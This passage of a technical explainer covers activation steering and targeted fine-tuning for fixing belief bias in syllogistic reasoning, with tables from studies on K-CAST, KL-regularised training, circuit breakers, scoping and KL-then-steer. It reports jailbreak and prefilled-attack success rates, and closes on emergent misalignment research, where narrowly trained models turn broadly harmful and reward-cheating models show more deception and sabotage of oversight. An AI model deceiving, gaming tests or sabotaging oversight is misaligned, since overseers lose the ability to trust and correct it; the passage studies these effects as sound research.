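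*Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study that Valentino co-authored. It edited layers 12 to 16 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, well before the three-quarter mark, and still obtained large gains. An engineer can therefore use probes to pick a few candidate layers, then compare edits to those layers on prompts kept apart from the final test.

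### What the content-effect score counts

The study's content-effect score differs from the one that Bertolazzi and colleagues use. The follow-up writes it out as the average of two gaps, both in percentage points:

gap 1 = |accuracy on believable conclusions − accuracy on unbelievable conclusions|

gap 2 = |accuracy on valid arguments − accuracy on invalid arguments|, computed separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions and then averaged

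Two invented models show why the choice of score matters.

| | Model influenced by believability | Model that favours "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable (% correct) | 100 | 50 |
| Valid, unbelievable (% correct) | 50 | 50 |
| Invalid, believable (% correct) | 50 | 100 |
| Invalid, unbelievable (% correct) | 100 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 75 | 75 |
| Content effect, by the formulas above | 25 | 25 |
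| Content effect, by the other measure (× 100) | 50 | 0 |

The model that favours "invalid" ignores believability, yet it gets the same score as the model that uses it. The score can therefore fall simply because a model has stopped favouring one of the two answers.

The original study may not have used exactly these formulas, because they can't give a value above 50 and the study reports 65.1 for one model. It may have computed the first gap separately for valid and invalid arguments. The two invented models would then score 50 and 25, so a plain preference for one answer would still count as a content effect.

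### The sweep of constant strengths

The steering vector is the model's mean activation when it judged validity correctly minus its mean activation when it judged validity incorrectly. Valentino and colleagues added it at strengths from −3 to 3 and reported the strength with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect.

| | Accuracy, unsteered (%) | Content effect, unsteered | Best strength | Accuracy, steered (%) | Content effect, steered |
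|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 | 44.0 | −0.9 | 73.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 30.8 | 0.9 | 85.1 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 74.1 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 77.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3 | 7.1 | 0 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 | 5.4 | −1.5 | 89.9 | 1.0 |

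No strength improved the ratio for Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the best strength was negative, meaning the edit moved activations away from those of correct answers. The vector therefore can't simply be a direction towards good reasoning.

When the researchers looked at valid and invalid arguments separately, they found a trade-off between accuracy on the two. Negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive strengths improved it on invalid ones. A positive strength therefore behaves much like a push towards the answer "invalid". This helps a model that answers "valid" too often, and a negative strength helps one that answers "invalid" too often. Neither does much for a model that makes both errors equally often, which may be why two of the models did not respond to steering.

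A simple control would leave the activations unchanged and add a constant to the model's score for the word "valid" just before it answers. If the best constant gave the same accuracies as the best steering strength, the vector would have corrected only a preference for one answer.

Steering did better than putting four solved examples in the prompt, but that is a weak baseline because the examples lowered the accuracy of six of the eight models. Having models write out their reasoning is a stronger baseline. In tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues, which used different syllogisms, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 90% and cut its content effect from 0.42 to 0.15 on their scale.

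### The nearest-neighbour gate

If negative strengths help with valid arguments and positive strengths with invalid ones, the best sign depends on whether the argument is valid. The researchers first adapted CAST to choose the sign, with one condition vector for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. The software compares the activation with both vectors and uses the sign for the closer match.

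A single condition vector averages over many different schemes and loses detail. K-CAST instead stores the activation of every training argument with its correct label. For a new argument, it takes these steps:

1. Record the activation.
2. Find the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Set y to 1 if most of these neighbours are valid and to −1 if most are invalid.
4. Apply h' = h − yαv.

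For example, if four of the five nearest neighbours are valid, y is 1 and the software subtracts αv, which pushes the model towards "valid".

| | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B: accuracy (%) | Qwen 2.5 3B: content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.8 | 17.5 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| CAST | 81.0 | 15.7 | 85.9 | 4.4 |
| K-CAST | 92.6 | 4.0 | 85.3 | 5.2 |

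In the study's most striking result, K-CAST raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by almost 15 points, although no constant steering strength had improved that model. K-CAST did not change Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy.

K-CAST steers every input, whether or not it belongs to the permitted region, and only the direction varies. If someone asked the model whether roses are flowers, K-CAST would still find the nearest stored syllogisms, use their votes to set a direction, and steer. To protect the forbidden region, an engineer would have to add a separate prompt gate that allows steering only on questions about validity.

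### Side effects outside the syllogisms

Valentino and colleagues measured side effects on three of the models, using each model's best constant strength. They did not repeat these tests with K-CAST.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity, English (%) | 2.0 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Rise in perplexity, Chinese (%) | 3.1 | 12.3 | 3.6 |
| Rise in perplexity, German (%) | 1.8 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
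| ProntoQA accuracy, unsteered → steered (%) | 49.6 → 53.6 | 62.2 → 52.2 | 53.6 → 56.4 |
| Rulebreakers accuracy, unsteered → steered (%) | 40.2 → 38.6 | 92.0 → 85.6 | 88.2 → 88.2 |

Only Llama's perplexity stays within the 2% limit of the example specification, and only on English and German, although the paper calls the effect on perplexity minimal. ProntoQA is a set of true-or-false puzzles that require several steps of deduction. Gemma's accuracy on it fell by 10 points, or 16% of its original score, to barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The other two models' gains mean less than they seem to, because both models started close to 50%.

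Rulebreakers is closer to the forbidden region. It tests whether a model can recognize conclusions that follow by formal logic but that a person with ordinary knowledge would not accept. A model pushed to ignore content should get worse at this, and Gemma's score fell by more than six points. Qwen's score did not change, though its individual answers may have.

None of these tests includes plain questions of fact, such as whether roses are flowers, so the study does not measure spillover in the sense used here. To check the effect of wording, the researchers built the vector with one instruction and tested it with instructions that GPT-4.5 had rephrased. Steering remained effective, although the best strength shifted somewhat.

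### How much the gate explains by itself

The nearest-neighbour vote predicts whether the argument is valid, the same question the model has to answer. If the push is strong enough to decide every answer, the steered model repeats the vote and has the same accuracy. The software could then output the vote and skip the remaining layers.

The obvious check is to report the vote's own accuracy beside the steered model's. Valentino and colleagues give no such figure, but the multilingual follow-up by Maraia and colleagues does so for a similar method. In it, a linear probe classifies the argument as valid or invalid, and the software moves the activation h towards C, the average activation of correctly judged arguments of that class:

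h' = h + α(C − h)

The table gives the results for English.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model, accuracy (%) | 78.1 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 58.9 |
| Probe alone, accuracy (%) | 97.3 | 97.4 | 93.2 | 91.7 |
| Steered model, accuracy (%) | 97.3 | 89.6 | 92.5 | 87.4 |

The steered model was never more accurate than the probe. The follow-up also reports that all four models answered correctly whenever the probe was right. That can't be true of the same answers for Gemma and Llama, because their accuracy was lower than the probe's. For Qwen and Mistral, the figures fit the simple account in which the model's answer follows the probe's classification.

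The researchers used a strength of 1, at which h cancels out of the formula and h' equals C. The later layers therefore receive the same vector at the edited token for every argument that the probe classifies as valid, whatever the argument is about. They can recover the argument's details only from the unedited tokens.

The probe may have learned to recognise patterns of "all", "some" and "no", because it was trained on thousands of correct labels and its training and test arguments come from the same 24 schemes. The follow-up instead describes steering as amplifying a latent ability, on the grounds that the probe reads the model's own activations, so the model must already have worked out something about validity and then failed to use it. But recognising the patterns would be enough to solve the task. In a 2026 competition on this problem at SemEval, a series of contests in language technology,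 Fu, He and colleagues (2026) extracted the form of each argument and looked it up in a table of valid forms. Their system got a perfect score in English without steering.

Researchers could test which account is right by leaving some schemes out of the training set and trying the probe on those. The follow-up includes a milder test, which keeps the form of the arguments but changes their wording, for example from "No planets are stars" to "Planets are in no way stars". With the new wording, the steered accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 97% to 89%. Its unsteered accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 78% to 68%.

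Some edits don't require predicting the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues built a vector from the mean activation on questions about validity minus the mean on questions about truth. They added it at 1.5 times its length to one late layer, with the same sign for every syllogism. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, slightly below the 0.096 measured with written reasoning. This is better evidence that the pull of believability weakened, because the edit contained no information about which arguments were valid. Their measure also doesn't count a uniform preference for one answer.

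However, accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable. With written reasoning, by contrast, accuracy reached 94.6%. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports that accuracy jumped to 96.70% with steering, but it gives the same figure for written reasoning, so this may be a copying error.

An edit can also target an argument's content. *Abstract Activation Spaces*, by Maraia and colleagues, the source of the earlier example about roses, trains small networks to convert the model's activation for "All flowers need water" into the one it would have for "All X need Y". The multilingual follow-up tried networks of this type, with a probe choosing between a network for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. Accuracy was about 97% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two designs reached only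 51% and 62%, apparently because the relation between concrete and abstract activations was too irregular to learn.

A separate classifier or a table of valid forms is simpler than steering for someone who only needs correct verdicts, and it leaves the language model unchanged. Steering would be worth the effort if the model had to use the corrected judgement in a longer answer, for instance to explain what is wrong with an argument, but these experiments scored only the verdict.

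### Choosing the strength on the test set

Valentino and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no separate set for choosing the strength. They ran the sweep on the 2,400 test arguments and reported the best value, so they chose the strength and scored it on the same arguments. The best strengths are all multiples of 0.3, which suggests they tried about 21 settings per model. Because one setting was 0, the reported ratio could not be worse than the unsteered model's.

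This hardly matters for the largest effects, because a gain of 15 points on 2,400 arguments is far too big to come from chance differences among 21 settings. The follow-up chose its strengths on validation data and still found gains of 17 to 29 points for the four models above.

The small differences and the ratios are much less reliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in all four groups, so believability has no effect on it. With 600 arguments per group, sampling error alone would give it an average content effect of about 1.2. Steered Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.96, which is below that. Its ratio rose from 16.5 to 93.7, an improvement of 468% by the paper's count, while its accuracy rose by one point. If its content effect had been 2, the ratio would have been about 45. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a similar problem with the competition's main score, which also combined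 accuracy and content effect and could heavily penalise very good systems for small fluctuations. Reporting the accuracy of each of the four groups, with its margin of error, is safer.

### Whether steering changes the heuristic or only the answer

Even a perfect score on held-out syllogisms would not show that the model had stopped relying on believability. An edit might change the information the model uses to work out its answer, or it might leave that process unchanged and push the result towards the right word. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, devised experiments that can distinguish these two effects.

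They began with a case where an edit clearly changes the working. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves in a small abstract puzzle and write down the state after each move. They then altered the model's internal record of one state but left the written text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the model was computing from the edited value.

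Next they looked at ordinary steering. They gave Qwen a prompt with examples of changing present-tense verbs to the past tense, and Llama a prompt with examples of translating English into Spanish. They shuffled the answers among the examples in each prompt, so that it no longer showed the task correctly. To restore the right behaviour, they used a function vector, a kind of steering vector averaged from parts of the model that help with the task. If the vector works by recreating the model's normal state, transplanting the activation from an unshuffled prompt at the same layer should work as well. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of transplanting activations at that layer and every later one.

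| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Transplanted activation, one layer | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Steering vector, full strength | 54 | 82 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Length of the full-strength vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |

The real activation had almost no effect, while a vector many times larger than any natural change had a large effect. Steering therefore did not restore the state the model normally reaches at that layer. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same length had effects of 61 to 67%, and a random direction of that length reached only 17.5%, so the effect was not specific to the intended vector. In Llama, only the intended vector worked.

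In another test, Shih and colleagues changed which output label stood for which answer. The unedited models adapted to the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones, so the vector was partly pushing the models towards a particular word.

These results come from word tasks, with one task and one layer per model, so they aren't enough to settle what happens with syllogisms. The finding about size may not carry over, because Valentino and colleagues' vector is the gap between the average activations of right and wrong answers, and their best constant strengths were at most 1.8 times that gap. But they steered at late layers, and the sign of the strength favoured one answer over the other. A push on the answer would explain both facts at least as well as a change in reasoning would.

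Anyone who steers a model on syllogisms can run similar tests. One is to have the model answer "A" for valid and "B" for invalid, then swap the letters without rebuilding the vector. The steered model will adapt to the swap if the vector acts on the judgement of validity, but will keep favouring the old letter if the vector acts on the letter itself. Another test is to have the model use its verdict in a second step, such as accepting a claim only if the argument for it is valid. If the vector changes the judgement, it should also change whether the model accepts the claim.

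## Fine-tuning a model to change in one region only

An engineer can also train a model to judge syllogisms by their form, instead of adding a vector each time the model runs. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only examples of the new behaviour, so nothing prevents the model's other answers from changing. Targeted fine-tuning adds prompts from the forbidden region and penalizes changes to the model's output on them.

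### The two-part objective

Let P be a set of permitted examples, each with a prompt x and a wanted answer y, and let F be a set of forbidden prompts. The original model, p₀, stays frozen while training adjusts a copy, p_θ, to minimise

L = (1/|P|) Σ −log p_θ(y|x) + β (1/|F|) Σ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x))

The first sum runs over P and falls as the model gives the wanted answers more probability. The second runs over F and is the mean KL divergence defined in the success criteria, now used as a training signal. It needs no labeled answers because it compares the model's output with the original model's. β sets how much change in the forbidden region the engineer will accept in exchange for progress in the permitted one.

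The table compares two possible results of training, using one prompt from each region. The permitted prompt is a question about whether "roses are flowers" follows from the two premises about water, and the intended answer is "no". The forbidden prompt is a question about whether it is true that roses are flowers.

| | Original model | Broad change | Selective change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "no", permitted prompt | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
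| Probability of "no", forbidden prompt | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| First term | 1.609 | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| Total with β = 0.1 | 1.609 | 0.139 | 0.223 |
| Total with β = 1 | 1.609 | 0.438 | 0.224 |

Training favours the broad change when β is 0.1 and the selective change when β is 1, because each has the lower total loss at that value. The two totals are equal when β is about 0.36. The broad change leaves the answer in the forbidden region at "yes", so counting changed answers would not detect its effect there.

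Raising β cannot help if the trainable part of the model cannot treat the two prompts differently. Suppose training can only add the same amount to the log-odds of "no" on both prompts. With β at 1, the best shift gives "no" a probability of 71% on the permitted prompt and 34% on the forbidden one. With β at 10, these probabilities fall to 38% and 11%, and the model again gets the syllogism wrong.

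The two models are identical at the first step, so the KL term and its gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment it produces) are both zero. The term therefore doesn't prevent the first drift and only pulls the model back afterwards. Some papers put the trained model first in the divergence. For the broad change above, that gives 0.556 instead of 0.333, so a β value from one paper may not suit another that uses the other order.

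### Choosing the examples and β

The permitted examples need all four kinds of syllogism in equal numbers. If they included only those where logic and believability conflict, the model could score perfectly by answering the opposite of what believability suggests. The forbidden prompts should include near-boundary pairs, a broad sample of ordinary use, and examples from any domain where a trial run causes damage. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* reports that training models to stop refusing in one domain also reduced refusals in others, and that a small set of examples from the affected domains largely restored those refusals.

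The two-part objective applies the penalty only to forbidden prompts, because on permitted prompts it could hinder the change being trained. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the penalty on the same examples that taught the new behaviour. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. On three versions of algebra with the meanings of the operator symbols swapped, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B reached 30 to 38% accuracy, but with a penalty weight of 0.1 the model scored 1% or less. The same penalty did not reduce accuracy on reading questions in Faroese, which was 45% with it and 42% without. The algebra is probably the closer parallel to a reasoning shortcut, because the model has to abandon a strong habit.

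Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary instructions and answers into the training data, with no KL term. Adding 5% did not stop the model from learning the swapped algebra. Answers taken from an existing dataset made the model less coherent as their number grew, whereas answers generated by the original model did not. Such answers also have a mathematical justification. If y is sampled from the original model, then

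average of −log p_θ(y|x) = KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) + a constant

so training on the original model's own answers is a noisy version of the second term.

The proportion of forbidden examples can change the effective β. The formula above averages each region separately, so adding forbidden prompts makes the estimate of the forbidden term more accurate without increasing its weight. If the software instead pools 95 permitted and 5 forbidden examples into one average, the forbidden term has only about a nineteenth of the permitted term's weight.

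The engineer trains several versions with different values of β, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and measures the efficacy and spillover of each on a tuning set. The engineer discards versions that exceed the spillover limit and runs the final test on the remaining version with the highest efficacy. If none has enough efficacy, the engineer needs better examples or a more flexible trainable part.

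### Full fine-tuning, adapters and ReFT

Full fine-tuning allows the most freedom in optimizing the objective, but it also gives the model the most ways to drift. A low-rank adapter restricts the change and makes the penalty easier to compute. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so the software can obtain p₀ with one extra pass instead of keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

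The best rank is hard to predict. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) trained two adapters to make Llama 2 7B refuse harmful requests. With the rank-1 adapter, 12.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded and the model scored 6.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. With the rank-128 adapter, the figures were 14.3% and 6.43. These differences may not be due to rank alone, because the rank-1 adapter changed every weight matrix in a layer and the rank-128 adapter changed only two.

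Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) leaves the weights alone and trains an edit to the activations. Its low-rank form, LoReFT, computes

h' = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

R has a few perpendicular rows, each of length 1, that span a small subspace. Rh is the activation's current position in that subspace, and Ah + b is the learned position that the edit moves it to. With four rows and activations of 4,096 numbers, the edit has 32,772 trainable numbers. Because the edit's size depends on h, training with the KL term can make it small on forbidden prompts.

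AxBench trains its steering vector with ReFT-r1, a rank-1 variant of ReFT that learns one vector w for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. During training, each token with hidden state h gets a score max(0, h·w), and the average of the k highest scores, multiplied by w, is added to every token's hidden state. If the scores are 0, 3, 1 and 5 and k is 2, each hidden state moves by 4w. A sequence with no sign of the concept barely changes. In the steering test, however, Wu and colleagues added w at a fixed strength, which removed this selectivity. Someone who wants to steer only in certain regions could keep the score-dependent strength used in training.

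### Circuit breakers

Training can also aim at activations instead of answers. Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 to stop models from giving harmful answers. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, adapted the method to other kinds of request. If r₀(x) is the original activation at a chosen layer and r(x) the activation during training, the two losses are

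forbidden prompts: |r₀(x) − r(x)|²

permitted prompts: max(0, cos(r₀(x), r(x)))

The loss is a weighted sum of two terms, and the weights change during training. The retain term keeps activations where they were. The second term falls to zero when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. For example, if the original activation is (3, 4), moving it to (4, 3) leaves the second term at 0.96, and moving it to (4, −3) reduces it to zero.

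In this study, the adapters covered only the first 20 layers, and the losses applied at layers 10 and 20. If the activations at layer 20 stay the same for every token, the answer stays the same, because the later layers have not changed.

The permitted loss specifies only what the activation should move away from, so the model usually produces broken text, often one token repeated many times. That is enough to block a request but not to correct a syllogism. To correct a syllogism, the loss would need a target, such as the model's activation when it reads the same argument with letters in place of nouns. Yunis and colleagues did not try this.

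### Scoping a model to one domain

The study by Yunis and colleagues, published at AAAI 2026, is the fullest comparison of training methods for a task with two regions. They define scoping as making a model f return a normal answer f(q) if the query q is relevant to its purpose, and a rejection symbol ⊥ if it is not. The answers to relevant queries must also stay good. The intervention makes the model reject queries, so irrelevant queries are the permitted region and relevant ones are the forbidden region. The permitted region is much larger than the forbidden one, as with CAST's "not" rules.

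The researchers compared six methods:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to answer only certain kinds of request
- supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to relevant queries and on "I cannot answer that." for the rest, with equal weight on the two losses
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer
- circuit breakers
- fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers
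- a probe, here a small network that reads the frozen model's activations and decides whether to let it answer

Every method that trained the model also used the system prompt. The queries came from a public collection of language tasks, and training used 2,048 relevant and 2,048 irrelevant ones. Tests on Mistral 7B covered two choices of domain. In the tables below, "new kinds" are categories of irrelevant query that were absent from training, and answer quality runs from 0 to 1.

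| Relevant: classification and text generation | Answer quality | Relevant queries rejected (%) | Irrelevant rejected, trained kinds (%) | Irrelevant rejected, new kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7 | 100 | 54 |
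| Probe | – | 19 | 100 | 91 |

| Relevant: mathematics and programming | Answer quality | Relevant queries rejected (%) | Irrelevant rejected, trained kinds (%) | Irrelevant rejected, new kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.15 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| DPO | 0.23 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.14 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.27 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
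| Probe | – | 4 | 100 | 93 |

Fine-tuned models did very well on the kinds of query they had seen in training. In the first domain, the model had trained on only two kinds of irrelevant query, and it rejected only 28% of irrelevant queries of other kinds. Before fine-tuning, the system prompt alone led it to reject more, so training had weakened an instruction that was partly working. Scores varied a lot between categories, and the 79% for circuit breakers has a spread of ±23 points.

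Fine-tuning gave the best answer quality but was not the best method for leaving a region unchanged. It nearly doubled answer quality in the first domain, which is good for a product but means that many answers in the forbidden region changed. With circuit breakers, both quality and wrongful rejections stayed almost the same as under the system prompt, which is the intended effect of the retain term. Individual answers could still have changed without affecting the averages, and the study did not count such changes. To keep the region unchanged, an engineer would replace the fine-tuning loss on relevant queries with the KL term.

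Performance on new kinds of query depended heavily on the variety of irrelevant queries in training. When sentiment analysis was the relevant domain and training included few kinds of irrelevant query, circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning became much stronger with more kinds, and the number of examples stayed at 2,048, so the gain came from variety. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe when varied examples are available, because small differences in the number of training steps could greatly change the results of circuit breakers.

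The extended version of the paper, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), includes a test closer to the boundary, where the model had to accept one summarisation task, such as news, and reject the others. All the trained methods did well when the training data included the neighbouring tasks, but several did badly when it did not. The extended version also reports attacks on the scoped models, such as a false system prompt or an earlier turn of conversation on a relevant subject. Fine-tuning alone gave poor protection, and no method came close to stopping every attack.

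### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls where in the model the learning from each region is stored, whereas the methods so far control what the model learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example, where 1 allows an adjustment and 0 blocks it. The engineer can thus make chosen data adjust only chosen parameters, and can later delete those parameters.

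The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss slightly more on general text than on hazardous biology text. After a little training on general text and retraining on two of the biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above on general text.

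*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method. Examples labelled for removal adjust only the designated parameters, and examples labelled for keeping run with those parameters switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples train everything. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general ability, it performed worse on biology than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out. One reason may be that unlabelled text on the subject to be removed mostly adjusts the designated parameters anyway, as unlabelled Spanish text did in a smaller experiment on removing Spanish. The method needed 6% more computation. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after a standard method that removes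 knowledge by fine-tuning.

Both papers apply routing during a model's initial training, so their methods don't help someone whose model is already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies routing at a later stage, to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Among the experts, training on hazardous text updates only a removable set, and training on general text updates only the original ones. Both kinds of text also train the router, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

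The methods in these papers remove knowledge, and none of the papers tests a reasoning shortcut. Also, a parameter that learned only from syllogisms still takes part in every answer, so routing doesn't determine which inputs the stored behaviour affects. To control that, an engineer could store the new behaviour in a separate adapter and load it only when a prompt gate opens. If the original weights are frozen, the model is exactly the original for every prompt that leaves the gate shut.

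### KL-then-steer

Training can also make a later run-time edit less damaging. In KL-then-steer, Stickland and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to give its original answers to ordinary prompts even while a steering vector was being added. They minimised

average over x and v of KL(p_θ with v added ‖ p₀ without v)

The prompts x came from a general set of 200,000 conversations, and the vectors v came from contrasts between troubling concepts, such as crime, and harmless ones, such as tennis. Each batch used a random steering strength. One batch in eight had no steering, which helped the model keep its abilities when no vector was present.

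This objective includes only the forbidden half of the two-part objective, so it could have taught the model to ignore steering everywhere. Steering still affected jailbreaks, probably because they don't resemble the training prompts. In the table, a prefilled attack is one where the attacker writes the opening of the harmful answer.

| | Size of steering strength | Jailbreaks that succeed (%) | Prefilled attacks that succeed (%) | MT-Bench |
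|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original model | 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| Original model | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4 | 90 | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |
| Refusal adapter, rank 128 | 0 | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer with refusal adapter | 0.125 | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |

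At the highest steering strength, KL-then-steer blocked as many attacks as plain steering and recovered about a quarter of the MT-Bench score that plain steering lost. The refusal adapter alone stopped more ordinary jailbreaks than either method and kept a much higher MT-Bench score, but it stopped slightly fewer prefilled attacks. The paper reports that its best combination cut jailbreaks by 44%, but its table shows a drop from 20.3% to 13.5%, which is about a third.

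The same trained model also did better than the original when steered with a vector for a different purpose. Without steering, the original model chose an answer the user suggested 71% of the time. A vector to counter this habit reduced the rate to 41% in the original model and 35% in the trained one, which also answered more questions correctly (41% compared with 37%).

KL-then-steer is most useful with a gate. The training aims to reduce the share of answers in forbidden regions that change when the gate wrongly opens. Stickland and colleagues used a probe as the gate, and it wrongly flagged 20% of MT-Bench prompts. With this gate, the steered original model scored 6.43 and the KL-then-steer model scored 6.59. The probe also missed many attacks, so gating raised the jailbreak success rate in the KL-then-steer model from 17.7% to 19.6%, close to the unsteered rate.

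Unlike a plain gated vector, this method changes the model's weights, so it may change answers in forbidden regions even when the gate stays shut. The researchers did not count such changes. The ordinary prompts used in training should exclude syllogisms, since including them would teach the model to resist the validity vector on the prompts that vector is meant to change.

### When to train and when to edit at run time

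Fine-tuning is the better choice when the new behaviour is too complicated to capture with one direction in activation space, or when no simple gate separates the permitted and forbidden regions. It requires enough varied examples from both regions, and the definition of the regions must stay fixed for some time.

Fine-tuning requires extra compute mostly up front. Stickland and colleagues needed 50 minutes on one graphics processor to train a refusal adapter and about 12 hours for KL-then-steer, whereas computing a difference in means takes only a few passes through the model. At run time, a rank-128 adapter on two matrices per layer takes roughly 512 times as many operations as adding a vector, though both add little to the computation of running the model itself. Merging the adapter into the weights removes the extra operations, but the change then applies to every prompt.

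A steering vector or a separate adapter is easy to switch off. Undoing full fine-tuning means restoring a saved copy of the original model, which will affect any service that depends on the fine-tuned one.

Editing activations requires access to the model's internals. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and for those customers training may be the only option. They usually can't add a KL term, but they can approximate one by mixing the original model's answers to forbidden prompts into the training data.

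Either run-time edits or fine-tuning can be the better choice when there are several regions. Run-time edits suit many small rules that change often, because software can add a different vector to each request in a batch. But false alarms add up across their gates, and the vectors can interfere with one another. Fine-tuning can teach a single adapter several rules together, with one loss for each permitted region and a shared KL term for everything outside them. Adding another rule means retraining the adapter and repeating the tests for every region, because any earlier behaviour may have changed.

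## Why narrow training spreads, and how to contain it

Targeted fine-tuning needs a term for the forbidden region because training on examples from one region often changes a model's behaviour in others. The best-studied case involves harmful behaviour rather than a reasoning shortcut. That work has produced several remedies that an engineer could also apply to a shortcut, but almost all tests so far concern harmful answers or writing style.

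### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. Every training answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. If coding requests are the permitted region, those other questions are in the forbidden region, and the harmful answers are spillover.

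Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so insecure code alone was not enough, and it mattered that the user had not asked for it.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the best-known rate, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount that the rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

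Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same spread with other kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of correct advice did not. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, had a similar effect on o3-mini when the grader rewarded wrong answers. But models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight without becoming broadly misaligned.

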